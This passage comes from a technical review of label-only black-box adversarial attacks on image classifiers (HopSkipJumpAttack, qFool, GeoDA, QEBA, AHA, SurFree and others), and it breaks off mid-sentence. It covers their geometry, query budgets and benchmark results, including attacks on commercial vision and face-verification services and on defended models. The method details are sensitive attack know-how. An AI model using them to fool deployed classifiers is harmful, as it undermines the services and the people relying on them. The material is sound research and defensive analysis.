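In high dimensions, dividing by $\sqrt{t}$ gives every estimate the same weight. Let $\hat{u}_t$ be the unit vector from the original to the boundary point in round $t$, and let $v_t$ be the estimate scaled to length 1. These two vectors are usually almost perpendicular. On a flat boundary, if the attacker never has to halve the step, the next direction is

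$$\hat{u}_{t+1} \approx \frac{\sqrt{t}\,\hat{u}_t + v_t}{\sqrt{t+1}} \approx \frac{\hat{u}_1 + v_1 + \dots + v_t}{\sqrt{t+1}}.$$

The attack thus keeps adding to one long sum, and the errors of early estimates continue to average out.

Chen and colleagues give a different justification for the step size. They prove that if the steps shrink as $t^{-q}$, with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, the attack converges to a point where the line from the original image is perpendicular to the boundary. The attack uses $q = 1/2$, just outside that range. The proof also assumes two classes and exact gradients, so it doesn't cover gradients estimated from labels. The attack's step size still did best in their tests on CIFAR-10. Searching a grid of step sizes used more queries at first and caught up later, and constant steps did worse.

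For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker keeps only the sign of each component of the estimate, moves every colour value by the same amount, and then returns to the boundary with the capped search described earlier. In the plane, the signs are (1, 1), so a step of 5 leads from (5, 0) to (10, 5), and the capped search ends at the best answer, (2.143, 2.143).

### What HopSkipJumpAttack achieved

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Boundary Attack and OPT on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives median distortions.

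| Goal and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted, $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Untargeted, $\ell_\infty$ | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
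| | OPT | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

In the untargeted $\ell_2$ test, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. The $\ell_\infty$ comparison is less fair, because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack only for $\ell_2$ distance. On handwritten digits, which have just 784 pixels, the advantage nearly vanished with enough queries. After 20,000, the untargeted median distances were 1.48 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 1.50 for the Boundary Attack.

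Chen and colleagues say that a targeted attack on ImageNet still takes tens of thousands of queries to make the change imperceptible, partly because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class and may get stuck in a poor local minimum. On CIFAR-10, their targeted attack matched the distortion of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. They report a similar match on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare an untargeted label-only attack with a targeted white-box one. Their targeted attack on ImageNet did not match the white-box attack's distortion within 25,000 queries.

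Chen and colleagues also attacked defended classifiers of handwritten digits. Defensive distillation did little to stop them. Region-based classification labels many random points in a small cube around the input and returns the majority label. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82 per cent of pictures at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 and on 93 per cent at an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. The random votes blur the boundary, so the researchers had to loosen the binary search to a tolerance of 0.01, and the attack converged slightly more slowly than on an ordinary network.

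Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial examples, held up much better. At the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attack succeeded only 11.0 per cent of the time with 50,000 queries. A white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps succeeded 7.4 per cent of the time. Because an attack that needs no gradient also mostly failed, these results are better evidence of robustness than a low success rate for a gradient attack alone.

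The attack doesn't need the classifier to be smooth. Chen and colleagues turned each digit into pure black and white and classified it with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. When every pixel value above 0.1 counted as white, about 96 per cent of the adversarial examples were within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.5 made the model harder to fool, and the median distance reached 3 after 3,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

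Chen and colleagues name two defences that target the method more directly. A service could limit queries close to the boundary, or return "unknown" whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Returning "unknown" would widen the boundary into a band where small steps no longer reveal the neighbouring class.

### How flat the boundary is

HopSkipJumpAttack requires the boundary to be approximately flat only over the length of a tiny test step, while qFool and GeoDA rely on it staying nearly flat from the test point to the adversarial point closest to the original image.

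The evidence is mixed, because how flat the boundary is depends on the direction. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 pictures. The curvature was close to zero along most directions but substantial along a few, and many pictures shared the same curved directions.

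That pattern helps the estimate because a random test step combines all directions, so a few curved ones among thousands hardly affect its label. The effect of curvature depends roughly on the average across directions, which is small.

The flat approximation is less accurate in the directions that lead to the nearest adversarial point, which are the ones an attacker most wants to find. Fawzi and colleagues collected the 200 most curved shared directions of each of two networks, where the approximation is worst, and measured how much of a change lay within them. Random noise had 25 per cent of its length there, while the smallest adversarial changes had 64 per cent for one network and 60 per cent for the other.

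In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found the same tendency in newer networks. On 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, the boundary curved more next to adversarial examples than between two ordinary pictures, and more along adversarial directions than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and further from the pictures. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates the problem with several flat slices through the space around one picture, where the boundary looks straight in some slices and bends sharply in others.

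Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who developed qFool, base their assumption on *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), a paper by Fawzi's group. Its curvature condition applies to the boundary between one pair of classes at a time. Where two such boundaries meet, the curvature can be very large or infinite, even for linear classifiers. An untargeted attacker can encounter these corners because $O$ contains every wrong class.

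### qFool: searching straight from the original

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, find a first boundary point by adding random noise to the original and searching back towards it. They estimate the normal vector there with the same sum of labelled directions. They then return to the original and search outwards along the estimate, rather than moving on from the boundary point. In the plane, a search from the origin along (0.71, 0.71) meets the boundary at a distance of 3.03, closer than HopSkipJumpAttack gets in two rounds.

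In high dimensions, the first estimate helps a lot, but each further one helps less. A flat boundary is hundreds of times further away in a typical random direction than in the best one. With 1,000 labels and the usual colour image, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.065 with the normal vector, so the boundary is about 15 times further away along the estimate than along the normal. The next search starts again from the original and uses only the new estimate, so on a flat boundary, a new estimate helps only if it is more accurate than the last.

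Liu and colleagues' attack keeps collecting labels at one boundary point until another batch no longer shortens the distance enough, then takes the resulting adversarial example as the next boundary point. With 10,000 queries, none of 250 pictures needed more than four rounds, and the last round used the most queries. The attack also adjusts the length of the test steps after each round so that about half the labels are adversarial.

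At this budget, qFool clearly beat the Boundary Attack on 50 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the root-mean-square change per colour value on the 0–255 scale, converted from the published median squared errors.

| Network | Boundary Attack | qFool | DeepFool (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues no longer search from the original, because the starting picture of the target class can be too far away for them to treat the boundary as flat. The attacker instead takes a small step from the boundary point along the estimated direction and searches back towards the original, much as in HopSkipJumpAttack. This did better than the Boundary Attack up to about 100,000 queries and worse after that.

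The choice of starting picture also mattered. Liu and colleagues tried to make a network label one picture of a school bus as a French loaf, a golden retriever or a sunflower, using three starting pictures for each label. After about 100,000 queries, the changes ranged from 4.5 to 7.6 steps per colour value. Starting from a picture closer to the bus picture did not reliably lead to a smaller change.

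They also tested the untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, using only the top tag it returned. They show two successes, one after 500 queries and one after 1,500, but give no success rate.

### GeoDA: one plane, several norms

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, turned the flat approximation into an explicit optimisation problem. Given a boundary point $x_b$ and an estimated normal vector $\hat{n}$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $v$ that reaches the estimated plane:

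$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{n}^\top (x_o + v) = \hat{n}^\top x_b.$$

For $p$ greater than 1, each component of the best change is proportional to

$$\mathrm{sign}(\hat{n}_i)\,|\hat{n}_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

The general formula printed in the paper omits the power, but the $\ell_2$ version of the attack correctly moves along the normal vector $\hat{n}$. As $p$ grows, the components of the change become equal in size, and only their signs matter. As $p$ approaches 1, the change concentrates on the largest component. In the plane, with the exact normal vector, the change is (1.8, 2.4) for $p = 2$, (2.143, 2.143) for $p = \infty$ and (0, 3.75) for $p = 1$.

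The $\ell_1$ case leads to an attack that changes few colour values. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so changing one is rarely enough. GeoDA pushes the values with the largest components to their limits and looks for the smallest number of changes that reaches the estimated plane. This calculation needs no queries because it tests points against the plane rather than the classifier. The result can therefore miss the real boundary, and Rahmati and colleagues reduce that risk by aiming a little beyond the plane. With 10,000 queries, they fooled ResNet-50 on 91 per cent of pictures and changed a median of 2.36 per cent of the values. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded every time and changed only 0.23 per cent.

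### Why GeoDA needs several rounds

If the boundary were flat and the normal vector exact, one round would be enough to find the nearest boundary point. A curved boundary can take more rounds. Suppose the original label covers a disc of radius 6 and $x_o$ is 3 units from its edge. An attacker who searches from $x_o$ at 53 degrees from the best direction meets the edge at a distance of 3.70. Searching from $x_o$ again, along the exact normal vector at that edge point, reduces the distance to 3.20, and another round reduces it to 3.05.

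In general, if $r$ is the smallest distance and $R$ is the radius of such a curved boundary, each round eventually multiplies the excess distance by

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^2,$$

which is one quarter here. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the excess shrinks by a constant factor when $r < R$. Their formula has an extra factor of $(R - r)/(R + r)$, apparently because the proof uses a wrong side length in one triangle.

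With estimates from labels, each round also adds an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N_t}$, where $N_t$ is the number of queries in that round. Later rounds correct part of the early errors, so the attacker can afford rough estimates at the start. To minimise the total error for a fixed number of queries, Rahmati and colleagues derive

$$\frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} \approx \lambda^{-2/3}.$$

They chose $\lambda = 0.6$ by running the attack on 10 separate pictures. With this value, each round gets about 41 per cent more queries than the one before. They fixed the first round at 70 queries, which gives 6 rounds for a budget of 1,000 and 14 for 20,000. The last round takes about 33 per cent of the smaller budget and 29 per cent of the larger one. In their comparison, a single round did worst, and equal rounds did worse than growing ones.

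Taken literally, $\lambda = 0.6$ would mean that the boundary's radius is only 1.3 times the distance to it, which is far from flat. But Rahmati and colleagues tuned the value for performance rather than measuring it, so it probably also compensates for noise that the derivation leaves out.

### How the attacks compare

Rahmati and colleagues tested the attacks on 350 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50. The table also includes the medians Chen and colleagues had reported for HopSkipJumpAttack on the same type of network. All figures are $\ell_2$ distortions for untargeted attacks.

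| Attack | Tested by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Chen and colleagues | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Rahmati and colleagues | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| qFool | Rahmati and colleagues | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 |
| GeoDA | Rahmati and colleagues | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |

GeoDA did best in the test reported in its paper, but its distortions were larger at every query budget than those Chen and colleagues had measured for HopSkipJumpAttack. The two tests used different pictures, so the table doesn't show which attack is better. The query counts are also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives the same three GeoDA medians for 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. Restricting the test steps to a low-frequency subspace reduced GeoDA's distortion further, to 8.16 after 1,000 queries.

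The paper understates the distortions of two white-box attacks, listing 0.026 for DeepFool and 0.034 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These figures match the mean squared errors in the qFool paper multiplied by 150,528, but converting them to $\ell_2$ distances also requires a square root, which gives 0.16 and 0.18. GeoDA's distortion after 20,000 queries is therefore about 7 times DeepFool's, rather than the 41 times implied by the listed figures.

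Maho and colleagues later ran GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack on 350 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18 network, starting both from the same adversarial pictures. After 1,000 queries, GeoDA had brought 52 per cent of the pictures below a distortion of 10, and HopSkipJumpAttack 23 per cent. After 10,000 queries, GeoDA was behind, with a mean distortion of 4.63 against 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that used smaller samples. This reversal is consistent with GeoDA gaining quickly from its first estimates but then discarding them. The low-frequency subspace, which only GeoDA used in this test, could also explain the reversal, because restricting the search in this way speeds up early progress but rules out some of the smallest changes.

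GeoDA and qFool also need fewer rounds of queries than HopSkipJumpAttack. The test points for one estimate are independent, so an attacker can send them all in one round. For 20,000 queries, Rahmati and colleagues count 3 rounds for qFool, 14 for GeoDA, 42 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 800 for the Boundary Attack.

### Distortion stands still during an estimate

The plateaus described earlier come from estimating the normal vector, since the attacker uses the labels of the test points only to compute the sum. By its 42nd round, HopSkipJumpAttack uses about 650 queries per estimate. The plateaus matter most when the budget is small. GeoDA's last estimate takes about 330 of 1,000 queries, and an attacker who runs out of queries just before finishing it gains nothing from those already used on it.

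Maho and colleagues found that the plateaus were still visible after averaging over 350 pictures, because each attack makes its estimates at the same query counts for every picture. They say the plateaus did not show in earlier papers because those papers plotted distortion against the number of rounds. That can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues plotted distortion against queries.

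Smaller samples shorten the plateaus without necessarily slowing the attack. Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack with initial samples of 100 and of 10. They report that the sample size did not affect how fast the attack converged, because less accurate estimates brought smaller but more frequent improvements. This fits the sum derived above, in which many rough estimates can add up to about the same direction as a few accurate ones. Their own attack, SurFree, goes further and uses no queries to estimate the normal vector.

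## 2019–2021: sampling fewer and better-chosen directions

The attacks described so far mostly draw their random directions evenly from the whole image space, and a typical direction gives very little information about the boundary. From about 2019, researchers began to favor certain directions, such as smooth patterns or directions close to ones that had already worked. Each choice relies on an assumption about images or networks, and when that assumption fails, the attack can produce an image further from the original than an unrestricted attack would.

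### How the dimension sets the cost

Suppose an attacker wants to estimate a gradient $g$, scaled to length 1, in a space of $d$ dimensions. They test $q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, and use the labels to flip every direction that points against $g$. Each direction then contributes its full alignment $|g^\top u_i|$, and the sum of the directions has length $\sqrt{q}$. The cosine of the angle between this sum and $g$ is therefore

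$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}} \sum_{i=1}^{q} |g^\top u_i|.$$

Squaring the sum gives $q$ squares, which average $1/d$ each, and $q(q-1)$ products of two different terms, which average $2/(\pi d)$ each. Dividing by $q$ leads to the formula that Xu and colleagues use:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q - 1)}{d}.$$

With 200 directions and the usual colour image, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.029, as given earlier for Sign-OPT. With the same number of directions in a space of 5,625 dimensions, such as a 75-by-75 grid, it is 0.15. Reaching 0.15 in the full image space would take about 5,400 queries instead of 200, because the number of queries needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the dimension.

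The cosine of 0.15 is measured against only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. If that part has a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's length, the cosine with the whole gradient is $0.15\rho$. A random subspace of 5,625 dimensions typically contains $\sqrt{5{,}625/150{,}528}$, or 19 per cent, of the gradient's length, which brings the cosine back to 0.029. The attacker gains only if the subspace contains more than 19 per cent of the gradient's length.

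Searching in a subspace also limits how small the final distortion can be. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $h$ from the original image, an attacker who stays in the subspace cannot reduce the distortion below $h/\rho$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, allowing only horizontal changes gives $\rho = 0.6$, so the attacker stops at (5, 0), at distance $3/0.6 = 5$. If $\rho$ is one half in the subspace of 5,625 dimensions, the first estimate is 2.6 times as accurate as in the full space, but the distortion never falls below twice the minimum. Restricting the search should therefore help most with small query budgets.

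### Smooth noise and the Biased Boundary Attack

Most attackers who restrict the search choose a low-frequency subspace, which contains changes that vary slowly across the picture. Brunner and colleagues gave two reasons for this choice. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so noise chosen independently for each pixel does not look like part of a photograph. Many defences also filter out fine-grained noise, and most of the winning defences in a 2017 competition relied on denoising, median filters or random transformations.

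They tested the idea in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, an open contest between attacks and defended classifiers. Their attack relied only on guessing, drawing random changes of a fixed length and using binary search to reduce the length whenever one worked. With 1,000 queries per picture, its median distortion against the five best models was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. If the boundaries were flat, this would mean that Perlin patterns aligned roughly 2.6 times as well with the normal vector. Filters probably don't explain the difference, because most of the winning models used adversarial training and none appeared to use a denoiser.

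The Biased Boundary Attack, their full method, keeps the random walk of Brendel and colleagues but changes how the attacker draws the sideways step:

- Perlin noise replaces independent noise.
- A mask multiplies the step, pixel by pixel, by the current difference between the adversarial picture and the original. The attack then makes its largest changes where the two pictures differ most.
- The gradient of a surrogate model pulls the step towards a direction that would work on the surrogate.

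Brunner and colleagues tested the combinations in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the same $\ell_2$ limit of 25.89 as before.

| Changes to the Boundary Attack | Success within 5,000 queries | Success within 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% | over 15,000 |
| Surrogate | 19% | 38% | over 15,000 |
| Mask | 22% | 44% | over 15,000 |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% | 10,826 |
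| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| All three | 48% | 85% | 5,432 |

The two changes that need no surrogate account for nearly all the improvement. The surrogate was a poor match for the attacked network, since a direct transfer attack from it succeeded on only 9 per cent of pictures. In the contest, the researchers used two surrogates, one adversarially trained. After 1,000 queries, Perlin noise reduced the median distortion from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogates reduced it to 9.5. This version came second among the targeted attacks.

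Using the mask assumes that areas where the pictures already match do not need to change. If the attacked network relies on such an area, the mask suppresses changes that would help. A surrogate can also suggest an unhelpful direction. When Brunner and colleagues tried to make a network label a cello as a black stork, using the surrogate alone left a larger distortion than using no bias, although combining all three biases reduced the distortion by 88 per cent. When they tried to turn a goose into a lipstick, adding the mask to the surrogate made the result slightly worse.

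They also tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision. To succeed, the attack had to make the top label contain the word "bear" and keep all returned labels from referring to a person. They show one photograph of a person that met both conditions after 346 queries, though the change to the image was still visible. Checking the second condition requires more than the top label, so this was not a pure label-only test.

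### The Evolutionary Attack

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used past successes to decide which parts of a picture to change. They attacked face verification, where the classifier has two labels, "same person" and "different people", and face identification, where each person is a class. Their method adapts an evolution strategy, an optimisation method that makes a random variant of the current solution and keeps the better of the two. One round works as follows:

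1. Draw a random value for each cell of a small picture with 45 by 45 cells and three colours. Cell $i$ has its own variance, proportional to $c_i$.
2. Keep one cell in 20, favouring those with a large $c_i$, and set the rest to zero.
3. Enlarge the small picture to the full 112 by 112 pixels by blending neighbouring cells. Add the result to the current adversarial picture, together with a small move towards the original.
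4. Query the new picture. If it is adversarial and closer to the original, keep it and update the variances.

The update uses a running record $p$ of successful steps. If $z$ is the latest successful step and $\sigma$ the overall step size, then

$$p \leftarrow 0.99\,p + \sqrt{0.0199}\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow 0.999\,c_i + 0.001\,p_i^2.$$

Cells that often changed in successful steps get a larger variance, so the attack changes them more often and by larger amounts. A full covariance matrix would also record which cells should change together, but for 6,075 cells it would have about 37 million entries.

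Dong and colleagues prove that the walk needs the deliberate move towards the original. Without it, and with equal variances in all $n$ dimensions, the chance that a random step brings the adversarial picture $x_a$ closer to $x_o$ is at most

$$\frac{4\lVert x_a - x_o\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 n^2}.$$

This is one in 35,000 when $\sigma$ is one hundredth of the distance, as in their attack, and the picture has 37,632 colour values. The result depends on $\sigma$ not shrinking as the dimension grows. A much shorter step brings the picture closer almost half the time, but only by a tiny amount.

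They tested each part of the attack on 500 pairs of photographs, trying to make a face recognition network fail to match two pictures of the same person. The table shows the change per colour value, on the 0–255 scale, after 10,000 queries to the ArcFace network. These figures are converted from average squared errors.

| Attack | Change per colour value |
|---|---|
| OPT | 13.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 9.9 |
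| Evolutionary Attack, all pixels alike | 5.2 |
| with adapted variances | 5.0 |
| with adapted variances and selected pixels | 4.1 |
| with the 45-by-45 grid as well | 1.8 |

The small grid helped far more than the variances, which adapt slowly. Replacing half of a variance's starting value takes about 690 successful steps. That is roughly 3,500 queries, because the attack adjusts the move towards the original image so that about one step in five succeeds. Selecting pixels with equal probability instead of by variance still gave 4.4, so most of the benefit of selection came from changing few pixels at a time rather than from choosing the ones that mattered.

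Searching on a grid works only if a smooth change is enough to fool the network. A grid of 15 by 15 cells was too coarse and left relatively large distortions. After many queries, even the best grid had little advantage left. At 100,000 queries its distortion was 1.0 steps per colour value, compared with 1.2 for the Boundary Attack.

Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial face verification service run by Tencent, using only its yes-or-no answers. On 10 pairs of photographs, with 10,000 queries per pair, their attack changed each colour value by about 13 steps on average, compared with 33 for both the Boundary Attack and OPT.

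### QEBA: a faster estimate with a worse finish

QEBA (Query-Efficient Boundary-Based Blackbox Attack, 2020) keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's estimator of the normal vector but draws the test directions from a subspace. This subspace can be chosen in three ways. The spatial version enlarges small random pictures, as in the Evolutionary Attack. The low-frequency version combines waves that vary slowly across the picture. The intrinsic version uses directions learned from data, so it also assumes that these directions suit the attacked network.

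In *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, Li, Ji and colleagues compared the spatial version with HopSkipJumpAttack in targeted attacks with 20,000 queries on 100 pairs of pictures. Dividing the published areas under the distortion curves by 20,000 gives the average distortion over the run.

| Network | HopSkipJumpAttack, average | HopSkipJumpAttack, final | QEBA, average | QEBA, final |
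|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.7 | 12.0 | 22.1 | 12.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 58.1 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 19.8 |
| CosFace (faces) | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| ArcFace (faces) | 6.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

QEBA had the lower average everywhere, but it finished level with HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 and behind it on both face networks. The limit of $h/\rho$ predicts this. On Inception-v3, which takes larger pictures, HopSkipJumpAttack probably still had much room to improve after 20,000 queries, so QEBA kept its early lead. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have only 3,072 colour values and the budget was 50,000 queries, QEBA finished behind, with a distortion of 0.76 against HopSkipJumpAttack's 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest changing the subspace during the attack but leave this to later work.

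### Bayesian optimisation with 1,000 queries

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to a few measurements of an unknown function and uses it to choose the next measurement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, tested it on classifiers that reveal scores. On handwritten digits, it needed 52 queries on average for a first success, compared with 494 for a method based on gradient estimates, but its changes to the images were about four times as large. For their label-only tests, they used gradient estimates instead.

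*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) used Bayesian optimisation with labels alone and a budget of 1,000 queries. The attacker fixes a distortion limit and looks for any adversarial change within it. Bayesian optimisation works poorly in high dimensions, so the attacker searches only small patterns of at most 18 by 18 values per colour, or 972 in total. The search maximises a function that is 0 if the altered picture is adversarial and −1 otherwise.

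The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the values at similar patterns as correlated. The correlation depends on the distance $r$ between two patterns, in units that the method fits to the data:

$$k(r) = e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}\left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right).$$

The correlation between two patterns is 0.52 at $r = 1$ and 0.14 at $r = 2$. The attacker starts with five random patterns, then always queries the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best value so far. Because the attack stops at its first success, every earlier value is −1. The model can therefore indicate only which patterns resemble failures, so the attacker's queries spread out.

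The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues made Sign-OPT-FFT by restricting Sign-OPT to low-frequency waves, as they did with their own attack.

| Attack | $\ell_2$ limit 5 | $\ell_2$ limit 10 | $\ell_2$ limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Sign-OPT-FFT | 14.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
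| Bayesian optimisation | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

At the largest limit, the low-frequency subspace accounts for about half of the lead over Sign-OPT. On another network, VGG-16, it accounts for nearly all of the lead, since Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 72.0 per cent of pictures and Sign-OPT-FFT on 70.8 per cent. The lead over Sign-OPT was much larger in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With a limit of 0.05 on ResNet-50, Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 67.5 per cent of pictures and Sign-OPT on 10.3 per cent.

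The choice of subspace mattered greatly. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the waves with random vectors in a test with an $\ell_2$ limit of 20, the success rate fell to 33 per cent. They did not compare their attack with random guessing from the same smooth patterns, so their results do not show how much the statistical model adds. Brunner and colleagues' guessing attack suggests that random guessing would have been a strong baseline.

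The reported savings in queries are also smaller than they look, because the averages cover only successful attacks. At the $\ell_2$ limit of 20, Bayesian optimisation used 55 queries on average and Sign-OPT-FFT used 903. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries raises these averages to about 370 and 946. Bayesian optimisation also doesn't reduce the distortion after its first success, whereas the other attacks do.

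### AHA: learning from failures too

The Evolutionary Attack learns only from successful steps, and its variances have no sign. If brightening a pixel worked, the attack becomes just as likely to darken it. Li and colleagues' own method, the Adaptive History-driven Attack or AHA, instead shifts the average of the random steps. It draws each direction $\eta$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1, and then updates the mean:

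$$m \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.99\,m + 0.01\,\eta & \text{if the new picture is adversarial,}\\ 0.99\,m - 0.01\,\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is close to HopSkipJumpAttack's sum of labelled directions, except that the attacker builds it from queries that also try to improve the picture.

Because $\eta$ already contains $m$, a success leaves the old mean intact and adds a little of the new random part, while a failure shrinks the old mean by 2 per cent. Fewer than 30 per cent of queries succeeded in the paper's tests, so the influence of older queries on the mean halves within about 50 queries. This decay is necessary because the normal vector changes as the picture moves. The method assumes the boundary is flat enough for a direction that worked recently to work again.

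AHA also adjusts how far each step moves towards the original. It divides the actual reduction in distance by the reduction the step should have achieved, averages this ratio over 30 queries to get $\bar r$, and multiplies the move by $(\bar r + 0.8)^2$. The move stays the same when $\bar r$ is 0.2. Replacing this rule with the older one-in-five rule raised the mean distortion on ResNet-50 only from 6.2 to 6.6, but small changes to the formula raised it more. Using 0.6 instead of 0.8, for example, raised it to 20.8.

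In the same targeted test as above, AHA's final distortion on ResNet-50 was about half of QEBA's and a quarter below the Evolutionary Attack's 8.2. Li and colleagues claim a reduction of at least 24.3 per cent, which is AHA's smallest lead over the Evolutionary Attack. But SurFree came closer to AHA than the Evolutionary Attack did on two of the three networks, and on VGG-16 it was only 9 per cent behind.

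As with the Evolutionary Attack, much of AHA's gain came from restricting its directions to a subspace. AHA draws them on a grid with one sixteenth as many values as the picture. Without the grid, its distortion was 10.8, worse than that of the Evolutionary Attack with a grid. Adding a second low-frequency filter to the grid raised the distortion to 16.2, presumably because too few useful directions were left. Within the subspace, learning from both successes and failures gave a distortion of 6.2, compared with 7.5 for successes alone and 7.0 for failures alone.

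AHA's larger steps are an advantage when the classifier rounds its input. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a distortion of 0.27, slightly better than AHA's 0.32. When the defender reduced the number of possible pixel values, HopSkipJumpAttack's distortion rose to 6.19 and AHA's to 1.02, probably because the rounding erased most of HopSkipJumpAttack's tiny test steps. In a small test on a commercial face verification service, with 10 pairs and 5,000 queries each, AHA reached a mean distortion of 10.9 and the Evolutionary Attack 14.5.

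### The same assumptions on a newer network

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, which detect patterns with small filters that slide across the picture. Xu and colleagues later used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to test the attacks on one such network, Inception-v4, and on Swin Transformer, which divides the picture into patches and compares them with each other. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distortions for untargeted attacks. Only the Biased Boundary Attack had a surrogate model.

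| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.4 | 14.2 | 29.4 | 14.1 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 42.7 | 10.8 | 49.2 | 15.7 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| AHA | 42.1 | 8.5 | 46.8 | 17.0 |

After 10,000 queries, QEBA's distortion was 3.2 times smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's on Inception-v4 but only 1.5 times smaller on Swin. On a flat boundary, sampling from a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions can improve the gradient estimate by a factor of at most four. If QEBA used a subspace of that size here, these ratios suggest that the subspace contained very roughly 80 per cent of the gradient's length for Inception-v4 and under 40 per cent for Swin. Xu and colleagues did not measure this, but it would mean that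 smooth changes approximate the gradient less well for Swin.

The two attacks that learn from their own history did worse than HopSkipJumpAttack on Swin, although both had beaten it on Inception-v4. One possible explanation is that Swin's boundary bends more, so old directions go out of date sooner. Another is a poorly matched subspace, which would also slow both attacks. In targeted attacks on Swin, AHA was still ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack after 10,000 queries (18.8 against 21.7) but had fallen behind by 20,000.

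## 2021–2025: using geometry to choose each step

An attacker who has picked a direction must still decide how far to turn towards it and how much closer to move to the original picture. The Boundary Attack chooses both by trial and error, and HopSkipJumpAttack follows a fixed schedule of step lengths. From 2021, several groups used elementary geometry to calculate the step. Most of their attacks test points on or near the same circle and differ mainly in how they choose the plane containing it.

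### SurFree: a circle in a random plane

SurFree, the attack by Maho and colleagues, uses no queries to estimate a normal vector. It starts from a boundary point $x_b$ at distance $d$ from the original $x_o$. Let $u$ be the unit vector from $x_o$ towards $x_b$, and let $v$ be a random unit vector perpendicular to $u$. The attacker searches only the plane that contains $x_o$ and these two directions. A point in it at distance $r$ from $x_o$ and at angle $\theta$ to $u$ is

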